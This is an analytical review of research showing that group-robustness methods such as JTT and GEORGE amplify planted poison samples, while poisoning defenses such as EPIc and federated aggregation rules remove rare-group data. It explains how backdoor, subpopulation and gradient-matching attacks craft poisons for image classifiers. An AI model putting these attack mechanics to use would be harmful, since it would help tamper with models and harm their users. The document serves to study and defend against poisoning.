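# "Like Oil and Water": why group robustness methods and data-poisoning defenses conflict

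## Rare groups, planted samples and the methods that look for them

Methods that give extra weight to rare groups in a model's training data also give extra weight to samples that an attacker has planted there, as Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues found in *Like Oil and Water* (2024). Defenses that delete planted samples also delete many samples from the rare groups.

Both findings concern classifiers, models that learn to assign a class label such as "waterbird" to a picture. Training uses thousands of labelled images and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Standard training minimizes the average loss over the whole training set. An average can hide poor results in small categories, so a model may be right on 97% of test images and still get two in five wrong in one such category. Work on group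 robustness tries to fix that. Work on data poisoning deals with tampering. Developers often scrape their training data from the web or collect it from users, so an outsider can add samples, called poisons, that teach the model something its developers do not want.

### Groups, and why ordinary training fails the small ones

A group is the set of training samples that share a class label and an incidental attribute. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The paper's second image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits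 with 162,770 training images. The model has to recognize blond hair, and the incidental attribute is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the images.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues noticed that earlier work had never formally defined a minority group, and proposed that a group *g* is one when

$$|g| \ll \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{h}|h|,$$

where the right-hand side is the average group size (all samples, divided by the number of labels times the number of attribute values). The average Waterbirds group has about 1,200 images, so waterbirds on land qualify easily, and so do landbirds on water. The "≪" sign sets no threshold, which leaves a case like CelebA's blond women to judgement; the authors count them as a majority group. With 1% of poison in the training set, the shares are:

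| Waterbirds | Share | CelebA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 72.0% | Non-blond women | 44.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | Non-blond men | 40.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | Blond women | 14.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | Blond men | 0.9% |
| Poisons | 1.0% | Poisons | 1.0% |

Ordinary training did poorly on the worst group in both datasets. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% on CelebA but 41.1% on the worst group. The background predicts the label for 95% of the Waterbirds training images, so a model that relies on it has a low average loss, and 56 exceptions barely raise it. With enough training, the model does fit the exceptions, reaching 100% training accuracy even on the worst group, but what it learns from them generalizes poorly to new images. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped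 after one epoch, a single pass through the data, accuracy on the worst group's training images was only 7.1%. The samples a model gets wrong early in training are therefore a fair guide to where the rare groups are.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, constructed a family of datasets in which a linear model's accuracy on the worst subclass falls towards zero as that subclass's share of the data approaches zero, while a method given the subclasses stays close to perfect. They also distinguished imbalance from what they call inherent hardness, where a subclass resembles another class and reweighting can't fix the problem.

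Where group labels exist, a developer can use them directly. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the average loss of the group where that loss is currently highest. With strong regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit individual samples, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% in Sagawa and colleagues' tests. But these labels are often missing, because some are demographic and raise privacy problems and others cost too much to collect. Training a filter for toxic comments this way would require someone to mark every identity mentioned in every comment.

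### Guessing the groups with JTT and GEORGE

Group robustness methods that don't use group labels work in two phases. They first identify samples that probably belong to minority groups (identification), then give those samples more weight (amplification).

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version, JTT. A first model trains in the ordinary way, but with strong regularization and for a limited number of epochs. JTT collects every training sample that this model misclassifies into an error set *E*. A second model then trains on the full dataset with the objective

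$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if sample } i \text{ is in } E,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on sample *i* and λ is, in practice, the number of copies of each error-set sample in the new training set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped the first model after 60 epochs on Waterbirds and used λ = 100; on CelebA they stopped it after one epoch and used λ = 50.

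With JTT, Liu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. They tuned their ordinary models for worst-group accuracy, so these start higher than Sagawa and colleagues'. JTT still needs group labels on a small validation set to choose settings such as λ. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%.

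JTT's error set is imprecise. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. On CelebA, blond men made up 9.4% of the error set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each sample in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by shifting the mix of groups rather than by finding particular images, and it never checks whether a misclassified sample is genuine.

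GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, relies on how a first model represents the images rather than on its mistakes:

1. A model trains on the class labels alone.
2. GEORGE takes the activations of the model's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers for each image, and compresses them to fewer dimensions.
3. Within each class it sorts the images into clusters, and an automatic score of how cleanly the clusters separate sets their number.
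4. A second model trains with group DRO, with the clusters standing in for the true groups.

If two subclasses of one class looked identical in the model's features, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features separate them at least partly, which is why clustering the features can help find the subclasses. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which were the ones that mattered, so Sohoni and colleagues split the data more finely and then filtered out the spurious clusters. Group DRO averages the loss inside each cluster before it compares clusters, so a sample in a small cluster counts for more than one in a large cluster. Across four image tasks, GEORGE cut the worst subclass's error rate by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true subclass labels.

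### How the attackers plant their samples

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a network can perform at a state-of-the-art level on its user's own data and still misbehave on inputs an attacker chooses. In a backdoor attack with wrong labels, the attacker plants images that carry a small mark, called the trigger, and a false label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, so the attacker can later add the trigger to other images to get them misclassified. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues placed a white square of 25 by 25 pixels near the bottom-right corner of images from majority groups and gave these images the label of the class that contains the smallest group. A typical Waterbirds poison is a landbird on land with a white square and the label "waterbird".

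That poison has the same label and background as the waterbirds on land. The match is deliberate, because the attacker in these experiments knows which groups are easiest to learn and crafts the poisons accordingly. The poisons are also about as numerous as the rare groups. They make up 1% of the training data, which is about 48 images on Waterbirds, compared with 56 genuine waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the poisons slightly outnumber the blond men.

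In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced an attack that aims to make a model fail on one kind of input and keep working on everything else. Its aim is broader than that of a targeted attack on a few chosen inputs, but narrower than that of an attack that degrades the model across the board. The attacker needs no trigger and doesn't alter inputs at test time. With 126 planted points, they raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, to 74%. In the variant that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran, the attacker picks a group by its annotated attributes and adds samples from it with the label flipped. They drew these samples from majority groups too and set the share of poison at 2%.

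Gradient matching leaves every label correct. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, wanted a model to misclassify one particular target image *xᵗ* as a class *y*ᵃᵈᵛ. The blunt way would be to insert the target with the wrong label, but a human checker could spot that. They instead added faint perturbations Δ to ordinary images of the class *y*ᵃᵈᵛ, chosen so that

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^{t},y^{\mathrm{adv}})\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i).$$

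The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a sample pushes the model's parameters. If the *P* poisons together push in the same direction as the mislabelled target would, training on them makes the model misclassify the target, even though the target never appears in the training data. In practice, Geiping and colleagues matched only the directions of the two gradients, not their magnitudes. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues chose five target images and took the images to perturb from the smallest group. One percent of Waterbirds is about 48 images and the smallest group has 56, so on this dataset the attack perturbs most of that group.

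### EPIc and the assumption that the two camps share

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIc, a defense that exploits a weakness of attacks like gradient matching. A poison works only if its gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different image and its gradient takes a different path, so for part of training that gradient resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other poisons. To find such samples, EPIc pauses training every few epochs after a warm-up period and compares the gradients within each class, using a last-layer approximation that takes little compute. It picks a set of medoids, real samples that best represent those around them, and assigns every sample to its nearest medoid. A medoid that represents only itself is isolated, and EPIc deletes it before training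 resumes.

On CIFAR-10 this cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%. That accuracy is an average over all images, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on small groups.

JTT and GEORGE boost the samples that a model finds hard or that sit in small clusters, while EPIc deletes the samples that stand apart from their class. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues trace both approaches to the assumption that the interesting samples are hard to learn, and they place EPIc among the defenses that assume this about poisons. Yang and colleagues' own analysis fits this only loosely. They found that the effective poisons were not the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and that deleting samples by those criteria removed more clean data and missed the poisons. EPIc instead looks for isolated gradients, which are a different property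 from high loss. Still, all three methods treat a sample's difference from most of its class as evidence of where it came from. This is a weaker similarity, but probably enough to cause trouble, because a waterbird on land and a landbird with a false label both differ from most of their class.

Other group robustness methods use signals that look different, such as disagreement among several models. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these methods to fail in the same way because measures of a sample's difficulty tend to correlate, but they did not test most of the methods experimentally.

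Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and Dumitras have become a little more cautious about how general the conflict is. They first presented the work at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, with a title that ended "Don't Mix". For the 2024 version at the ICLR conference, Sicheng Zhu and Furong Huang joined as coauthors, the ending became "May Be at Odds", and the abstract added an impossibility theorem. The paper was posted on arXiv in April 2025. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, by Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, had already examined how such defenses affect a model's bias.

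### Measures and the three cases

Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a common image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy of any group, and overall test accuracy, which depends mostly on the majority groups. For each group and for the poisons, they also measured the percentage that JTT and GEORGE each select for amplification and the percentage that EPIc deletes.

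Attack success rate depends on the attack:

- For the backdoor, it is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.
- For gradient matching, it is the share of target images that the model misclassifies. With five targets, a single run can only move in steps of 20 points.
- For the subpopulation attack, it is the relative drop in accuracy on the attacked group compared with a model trained on clean data. It can be negative if a defense happens to improve that group.

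"Like Oil and Water" isolates the effect of a method's mistakes by comparing the standard method with an ideal version and a worst-case version. In the tests of JTT and GEORGE, the ideal version amplifies none of the poisons and the worst-case version amplifies all of them. The poisons stay in the training set even in the ideal version, but they get no extra weight. In the tests of EPIc, which use a random tenth of CelebA, the ideal version never deletes minority samples and the worst-case version deletes them as early as possible. If the standard method's result is close to the worst case, the method is making nearly all the mistakes it could. A developer could not deploy the ideal version, because it requires knowing in advance which samples are poisons or belong to a minority group.

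## Upweighting rare groups also upweights poison

In tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, JTT and GEORGE selected poisons for extra weight just as reliably as they selected examples from the smallest group. Across five combinations of method, dataset and attack, they selected 93.4–96.7% of the smallest group and 98.2–100% of the poisons, but only 4.8–12.5% of the large groups. When GEORGE chose the number of clusters automatically, one small cluster still consisted mostly of poisons and waterbirds on land.

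"Like Oil and Water" concludes that these methods are more likely to amplify a poison than a genuine rare sample. The difference is tiny on Waterbirds, where JTT missed an average of about one of the 48 poisons and three of the 56 waterbirds on land in the backdoor test. The gradient-matching comparison is even weaker evidence, because that attack leaves only eight or nine images of the smallest group untouched. On CelebA, which has more than 1,600 poisons, the gap between 99.9% and 96.7% is small but consistent across runs.

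### From 1% of the data to 11%

The published figures are enough to calculate how much poison JTT's second model sees. Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the training data and JTT flags a fraction *f* of it. With 100 copies of each flagged sample, the group's weight becomes *s*(1 + 99*f*), and dividing by the total weight of all groups gives its new share. For the Waterbirds backdoor:

| | Share of original data | Flagged by JTT | Share after upsampling (calculated) |
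|---|---|---|---|
| Two large groups | 94.0% | 5.0% | 61.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 36.9% | 15.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 94.6% | 12.4% |
| Poisons | 1.0% | 98.5% | 10.8% |

The attacker plants 1% of the data, but after JTT's upweighting the poison makes up about 11% of it, nearly as much as the group that JTT is meant to help. On CelebA, where JTT makes 50 copies, the same calculation gives about 7.5%.

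### What the attacker gains

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the following attack success rates, in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Method, dataset and attack | Ideal case | Standard | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 0.1 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 20.9 ± 7.9 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 15.8 ± 3.9 | 16.5 ± 2.9 |
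| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 31.4 ± 6.0 | 24.0 ± 3.3 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 13.3 ± 11.5 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |

The standard methods do about as badly as versions forced to amplify every poison. For the subpopulation attack, the standard version does even worse than the forced one. That difference must be noise, because JTT already flags 98.2% of these poisons and the two versions differ by only a couple of images. Gaps of seven points can therefore arise by chance here.

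The backdoor is much more effective on CelebA than on Waterbirds, even though poison makes up a smaller share of the upsampled data. "Like Oil and Water" suggests that CelebA's greater size and variety make poisoning easier. Because CelebA is larger, the attacker has also planted far more distinct images.

A developer might not notice the CelebA backdoor. Worst-group accuracy was 79.3% with the poisons amplified and 79.2% without, and overall accuracy fell by only one point. The subpopulation attack on Waterbirds is easier to spot, because it cut worst-group accuracy from 82.3% to 61.6% and overall accuracy from 90.8% to 66.0%.

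### "Without amplification" is not ordinary training

According to the paper's abstract, amplification can raise the attacker's success "from 0% without amplification to over 97% with it". The 0% comes from the ideal case for CelebA, in which JTT still runs but gives the poisons no extra weight, rather than from ordinary training.

This baseline exaggerates the contrast because the ideal case dilutes the poison to well below its level in ordinary training. When JTT copies thousands of other images but not the poisons, the poisons' share of the data falls from 1% to about 0.12% on Waterbirds and 0.16% on CelebA, by the same calculation as above. The experiment does show that amplifying the poisons, rather than some other feature of JTT, makes the backdoor work. It can't show how much risk a developer adds by switching from ordinary training to JTT, and the paper's tables don't include the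 backdoor's success rate after ordinary training.

They do include that comparison for the subpopulation attack on CelebA:

| Poison in training data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
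| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

This is probably the paper's most informative result for someone deciding whether to use JTT. The attack doesn't harm ordinary training at any dose, but it does harm JTT. JTT still keeps most of its benefit until the poison reaches 1%. At 2%, the attack has erased almost all of that benefit, though JTT's worst-group accuracy is still no lower than that of ordinary training.

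### How firm the numbers are

The evidence for gradient matching, the attack with correct labels, is weak. Each run had only five targets, so 20.0 ± 0.0 in the standard case means the attack hit one target in every run. In the ideal case, 13.3 ± 11.5 means it hit one target in two runs and none in the third, so the two cases differ by one image in one run. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the test with 100 targets and got 5.6% in the ideal case and 8.6% in the standard case, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect therefore looks real, but it is only three percentage points.

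The backdoor results are much stronger, though some vary widely. With JTT on Waterbirds, attack success rose from 3.5% at a poison share of 0.4% to 16.8% at 0.8%, while the ideal case stayed at or below 0.5%. At a 2% poison share, JTT's attack success was 59.8 ± 45.9%. With three runs, that mean and deviation are possible only if one run was below 10% and the other two were above 70%, so the mean isn't representative of any run. GEORGE's result at the same poison share, 52.5 ± 7.1%, varies less.

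Changing JTT's settings did not remove the problem. The authors varied how long the first model trains and how many copies JTT makes:

| Setting changed (Waterbirds backdoor) | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 60 epochs, 100 copies | 20.4 ± 5.9% | 78.0% |
| 40 epochs | 45.7 ± 31.5% | 65.3% |
| 80 epochs | 17.7 ± 5.5% | 80.9% |
| 200 epochs | 29.5 ± 8.5% | 83.1% |
| 20 copies | 66.6 ± 10.0% | 72.3% |
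| 50 copies | 28.8 ± 6.6% | 79.6% |
| 150 copies | 29.4 ± 34.4% | 64.6% |

A developer who tuned for worst-group accuracy would choose 200 epochs, where the attack succeeds at least as often as in the original setting. Reducing the number of copies to 20 lowered the poison's share of the upsampled data from 11% to about 8%, yet the attack succeeded more than three times as often. "Like Oil and Water" calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. Attack success evidently depends on more than the poison's share of the data, and reducing the amplification is not a dependable fix. In the ideal case, attack success never exceeded 1.3% in these settings.

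The attack succeeded more often on a larger network, a pretrained ResNet-50. Its success rate was 70.6 ± 13.8% when the first model was trained for 60 epochs and 56.5 ± 21.2% when it was trained for 200, compared with less than 1% in the ideal cases. The authors think the network's extra capacity helps it learn the backdoor. When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, the attack succeeded 34.5 ± 26.4% of the time, but that model's worst-group accuracy was only 41.0%, so few developers would want it.

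The attacker doesn't need to know about the groups either. When the attacker drew CelebA images from a single class without regard to gender, the backdoor still worked 90.7% of the time with the non-blond class and 97.3% with the blond class. But the choice of group can matter. Poisons made from blond men succeeded only 0.1% of the time, while those made from any one of the other three groups succeeded at least 91.2% of the time.

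JTT also flagged 97.4–100% of the poisons in three datasets from Spawrious, a benchmark for testing reliance on incidental features. This result supports a narrower claim than the others. JTT flagged no more than 10% of any genuine group there, so the poisons were almost the only samples it found consistently, rather than being found along with rare samples. "Like Oil and Water" reports only which samples JTT selected on Spawrious, not whether an attack succeeded.

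### Methods that use other signals

The authors tested one further method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains only a model's last layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give its weight for sample *i* as

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where *p̂ᵢ* is the probability that the first model gives to the sample's label, β corrects for the size of the class, and γ sets how strongly the method favors samples the model gets wrong. They attribute AFR's success mainly to the better balance of groups that these weights produce.

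A false label also has a low *p̂ᵢ*, so AFR would be expected to amplify poisons. At 1% poison, the subpopulation attack's success rate was 14.4% with AFR and 5.3% with ordinary training; at 0.5% poison, the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. The dataset is uncertain because Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues identify it as MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in the text but as CelebA in the table's caption. MultiNLI seems more likely, because ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 68–70% in this table but only 41–47% in their other CelebA results for the same attack.

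They extend the claim to four more methods by argument alone:

- Correct-n-Contrast uses contrastive learning to pull together the internal representations of samples that share a label but get different predictions. A poison labelled "waterbird" would move closer to real waterbirds, which would help the model accept its false label.
- Dropout disagreement runs a model several times with random parts switched off and amplifies samples on which the runs disagree. The authors expect poisons to cause such disagreement because they are hard to learn.
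- A "biased committee" trains several models and amplifies samples on which they disagree. The authors expect more of the members to misclassify poisons.
- SELF, another last-layer method, can select samples by errors or by disagreement. Its most promising version compares a finished model with an earlier copy of itself, and hard samples are the ones that models learn late.

The argument is plausible for methods that compare predictions with labels, but less so for dropout disagreement. A landbird on land with a false label may be easy to classify, and every dropout run could confidently predict "landbird". Its loss would be high, but the runs would not disagree. If the model has partly learned the trigger, the runs might disagree, so only an experiment could settle this.

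Research on accidental labelling errors gives some independent evidence. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped labels in the data used to retrain the last layer. With 10% of labels wrong, SELF's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6%. A good model's correct predictions differ from the wrong labels, so mislabelled majority samples fill the error set, and SELF then keeps the samples with the highest loss. This supports the prediction in "Like Oil and Water" for the error-based version of SELF, although the errors were random rather than an attack, and ten times as common as poison usually is.

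The same experiments also support the doubt about selecting samples by whether the model's predictions disagree with their labels. A method called END instead selects samples by how uncertain the predictions are. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 81.8% and 84.2% with up to 30% of labels wrong. But on clean data, END reached only 82.8%, ten points below SELF.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

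Many newer methods still select samples by a model's errors on them. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes the typical approach as training a biased model and inferring the groups from its predictions. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) keeps only misclassified samples whose loss is far above average. A sample with a false label that the model confidently rejects would easily pass this filter. When the incidental attribute is unlabeled, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a model on CelebA for one epoch and uses its mistakes, as JTT does. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) weights samples by the same exponential as AFR, without the class correction, and uses the weights to learn a small adjustment to the model's outputs.

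Other recent methods combine errors with clusters or replace errors with a related measure. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) clusters texts and uses a language model to write variations on the highest-loss examples of underrepresented labels. If one of those examples were poisoned, its false label could spread to new texts, though the rewriting might destroy a trigger. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a sample lies closer to the average of its own class or another class's. Mislabelled samples should score badly on this measure too. But ProME splits the data in half at the median score and penalizes differences between the halves, so it has no equivalent of JTT's hundredfold copying and would probably amplify a small amount of poison much less.

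Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, criticize single difficulty scores because the background dominates them. They train one model to rely on the background and another to learn the bird, and add up each sample's losses separately for each model. In principle this could help distinguish poison from rare samples, because a real waterbird on land should be hard only for the background model, while a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" should be hard for both. This could fail if the second model learns the trigger, a white square, instead of the bird.

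Using a different signal doesn't by itself make a method safe. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a sample's sensitivity to perturbation and raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. Its detector flags about twice as many samples as the minority groups contain. According to the paper, this is acceptable because upweighting a correctly classified majority sample does little harm. That is true of clean data, but not of a dataset in which some of the extra samples are poisons.

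Two methods depart from the pattern, and both compare the training data with a smaller set of samples whose groups are known. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), almost all minority samples with wrong labels received weights close to zero, while most correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority samples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) sets each sample's weight by comparing it with minority samples from the validation set. Both results concern mislabelled data, not samples that an attacker designed to get past the comparison.

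## Filtering out poison also filters out rare groups

EPIc deletes training samples whose gradients are far from those of others in their class. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran it against all three attacks on Waterbirds and against the backdoor on a random tenth of CelebA. It deleted poisons and members of the smallest group at similar rates, eventually removing nearly all the poisons and most of the group. The large groups shrank far more slowly. Landbirds on water, the second-rarest Waterbirds group, fell in between.

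### The cost in worst-group accuracy

The authors measured the harm by comparing standard EPIc with the ideal version, which spares every minority sample, and with the worst case. All three versions can still delete poisons. The results, in percent, were:

| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, ideal | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, worst case | Overall accuracy, standard |
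|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (10%), backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 | 94.0 |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 | 95.0 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 | 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 | 94.6 |

On CelebA, the deletions lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points. Overall accuracy stayed at about 94%, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not notice the drop.

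The deletions also did not improve security. Attack success rates for the ideal and standard versions were within half a percentage point of each other in every test. They were below 1% in all tests except gradient matching, where both were 13.3%. If EPIc had been able to identify the minority samples, it could have kept them all and stopped the attacks equally well.

The CelebA result is fairly solid, since the gap is more than three times either standard deviation. The Waterbirds gaps of 3.2, 3.8 and 6.7 points are all in the same direction, but none would be convincing alone because they are about as large as the variation between runs. Changing the share of backdoor poison on Waterbirds didn't make the effect clearer. The gap was 3.6 points at 0.5% poison and 0.3 points at 2%.

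Under gradient matching, even the ideal version reached only 50.2%, probably because that attack alters most of the smallest group before EPIc deletes anything.

The paper's introduction reports that an effective defense can reduce the minority group's accuracy by as much as 15%. That figure comes from the comparison with ideal EPIc, not with an undefended model. The closest undefended results in the paper are for ordinary training on the full CelebA dataset under the subpopulation attack, where worst-group accuracy was between 41% and 47%. EPIc reached 43.6% on the full dataset under the backdoor attack. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it gives no sign that EPIc was less accurate on blond men than ordinary training would have been.

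### The gap shrinks with more data

The 14.3-point gap also depends on using only a tenth of CelebA. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the test on larger portions of the dataset:

| Portion of CelebA | Ideal | Standard | Worst case | Gap between ideal and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3 ± 1.6 | 43.1 ± 5.5 | 32.3 ± 2.7 | 9.2 |
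| 50% | 50.3 ± 1.9 | 46.4 ± 2.8 | 32.0 ± 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9 ± 5.8 | 43.6 ± 3.0 | 37.7 ± 3.8 | 2.3 |

"Like Oil and Water" describes the gap as persistent. The gap keeps the same sign, but on the full dataset it is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The abstract gives the figures for the 10% sample, 55% and 41%, without mentioning the sample.

On the smallest sample, standard EPIc did 72% of the damage that the worst-case version did, compared with 21% on half the dataset and 28% on the full dataset. The share may be lower on the larger samples because EPIc looks for isolated examples. A tenth of CelebA contains about 140 blond men and the full dataset nearly 1,400, so each blond man in the full dataset is more likely to have a close neighbor. "Like Oil and Water" doesn't report how many blond men EPIc deleted from the larger samples, which would test this explanation.

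It also can't fully explain the narrowing, because most of that comes from the ideal version getting worse. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 8.9 points between the smallest and largest samples, while standard EPIc's rose by 3.1. More data would normally help a rare group, and the paper doesn't explain the decline.

Other research points in the opposite direction. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defenses against one risk affect other risks, cites earlier work in which outlier removal increased bias against minorities, and a larger training set led to more minority records being classed as outliers. The two results may be compatible, though, because a larger number of deletions isn't necessarily a larger share of the group.

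### Other filters

Jagielski and colleagues found another way for a filter to remove the wrong data. They tested TRIM, a defense that repeatedly trains a model and drops the samples with the highest loss. In an artificial example with three clusters of 20 points each, they planted 30 poisons in one cluster. Because the poisons outnumbered the genuine points there, the model learned the false label and had a high loss on the genuine points. TRIM then deleted genuine data and made the attack worse.

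TRIM had mixed results on real data, even though Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoned examples. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, it reduced the accuracy loss for the most heavily damaged subpopulation from 48 percentage points to zero. For another subpopulation, the loss rose from 24 points to 26.

"Like Oil and Water" also tests two defenses that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal representations. Activation clustering caught every poison on UTKFace but deleted 25.7% of the training set. The attacked subpopulation still lost 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 22.2 without the defense. Spectral signatures deleted 15% of a set of movie reviews and caught 13.3% of the poisons, slightly fewer than random deletion would catch on average. These figures show how much genuine data a filter can discard, but not which groups the data came from.

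Baracaldo and colleagues found in their 2022 benchmark that many of the defenses they tested gained robustness to poison by making the model's decisions less fair across subgroups. They recommended that standard tests of poisoning defenses include a fairness measure.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tried STRIP, which perturbs each input while a model is in use and flags the input if the model's predictions stay unusually confident. Every threshold that caught the images with a trigger also flagged clean ones, possibly because the strong regularization used for group robustness makes the model's predictions less confident on all kinds of images.

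### Defenses in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone users train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to the model, called updates, to a central server. The server usually averages the updates. A malicious participant can send a harmful update, so some servers limit the influence of unusual ones.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested three such defenses with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the updates for each model parameter. Trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the rest. SparseFed changes fewer than 5% of the parameters at each step. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with ordinary averaging:

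| Defense | Participants with minority samples | Loss in worst-group accuracy | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Data spread evenly | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Data spread evenly | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | Data spread evenly | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Data spread evenly | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Only 10% of participants | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

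The median gives the cleanest result, because accuracy on the worst group fell 23.7 points while overall accuracy didn't fall. The SparseFed results vary so much that some of its models may simply have trained badly. Trimmed mean did more harm than the median, which is strange because with ten updates it averages the middle six values, so it should behave more like ordinary averaging. The paper reports no attack success rates for these tests, so they show the harm the defenses did but not how much protection they provided.

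*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whose updates a defense rejects in a form of federated learning that gives more influence to participants whom the model serves badly. The training method multiplies each participant's update by a power of that participant's loss, which makes these participants' updates larger. A defense called H-nobs rejects large updates, so it tends to reject the participants that the training method is meant to help.

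Each round had ten honest and four malicious participants, and H-nobs could reject four updates. Across four datasets and seven attacks, it rejected 22–36% of the updates from the 20% of honest participants with the highest loss. Under the worst attack for each dataset, it rejected 70–92% of them. It caught 61–69% of the malicious updates. If it always used all four rejections, it rejected about 15% of all honest updates on the image dataset CIFAR-10, but 35% of those with the highest loss. BOBA, a defense that checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of classes, rejected at most 6% of the high-loss honest updates, but caught only 14–37% of the malicious ones.

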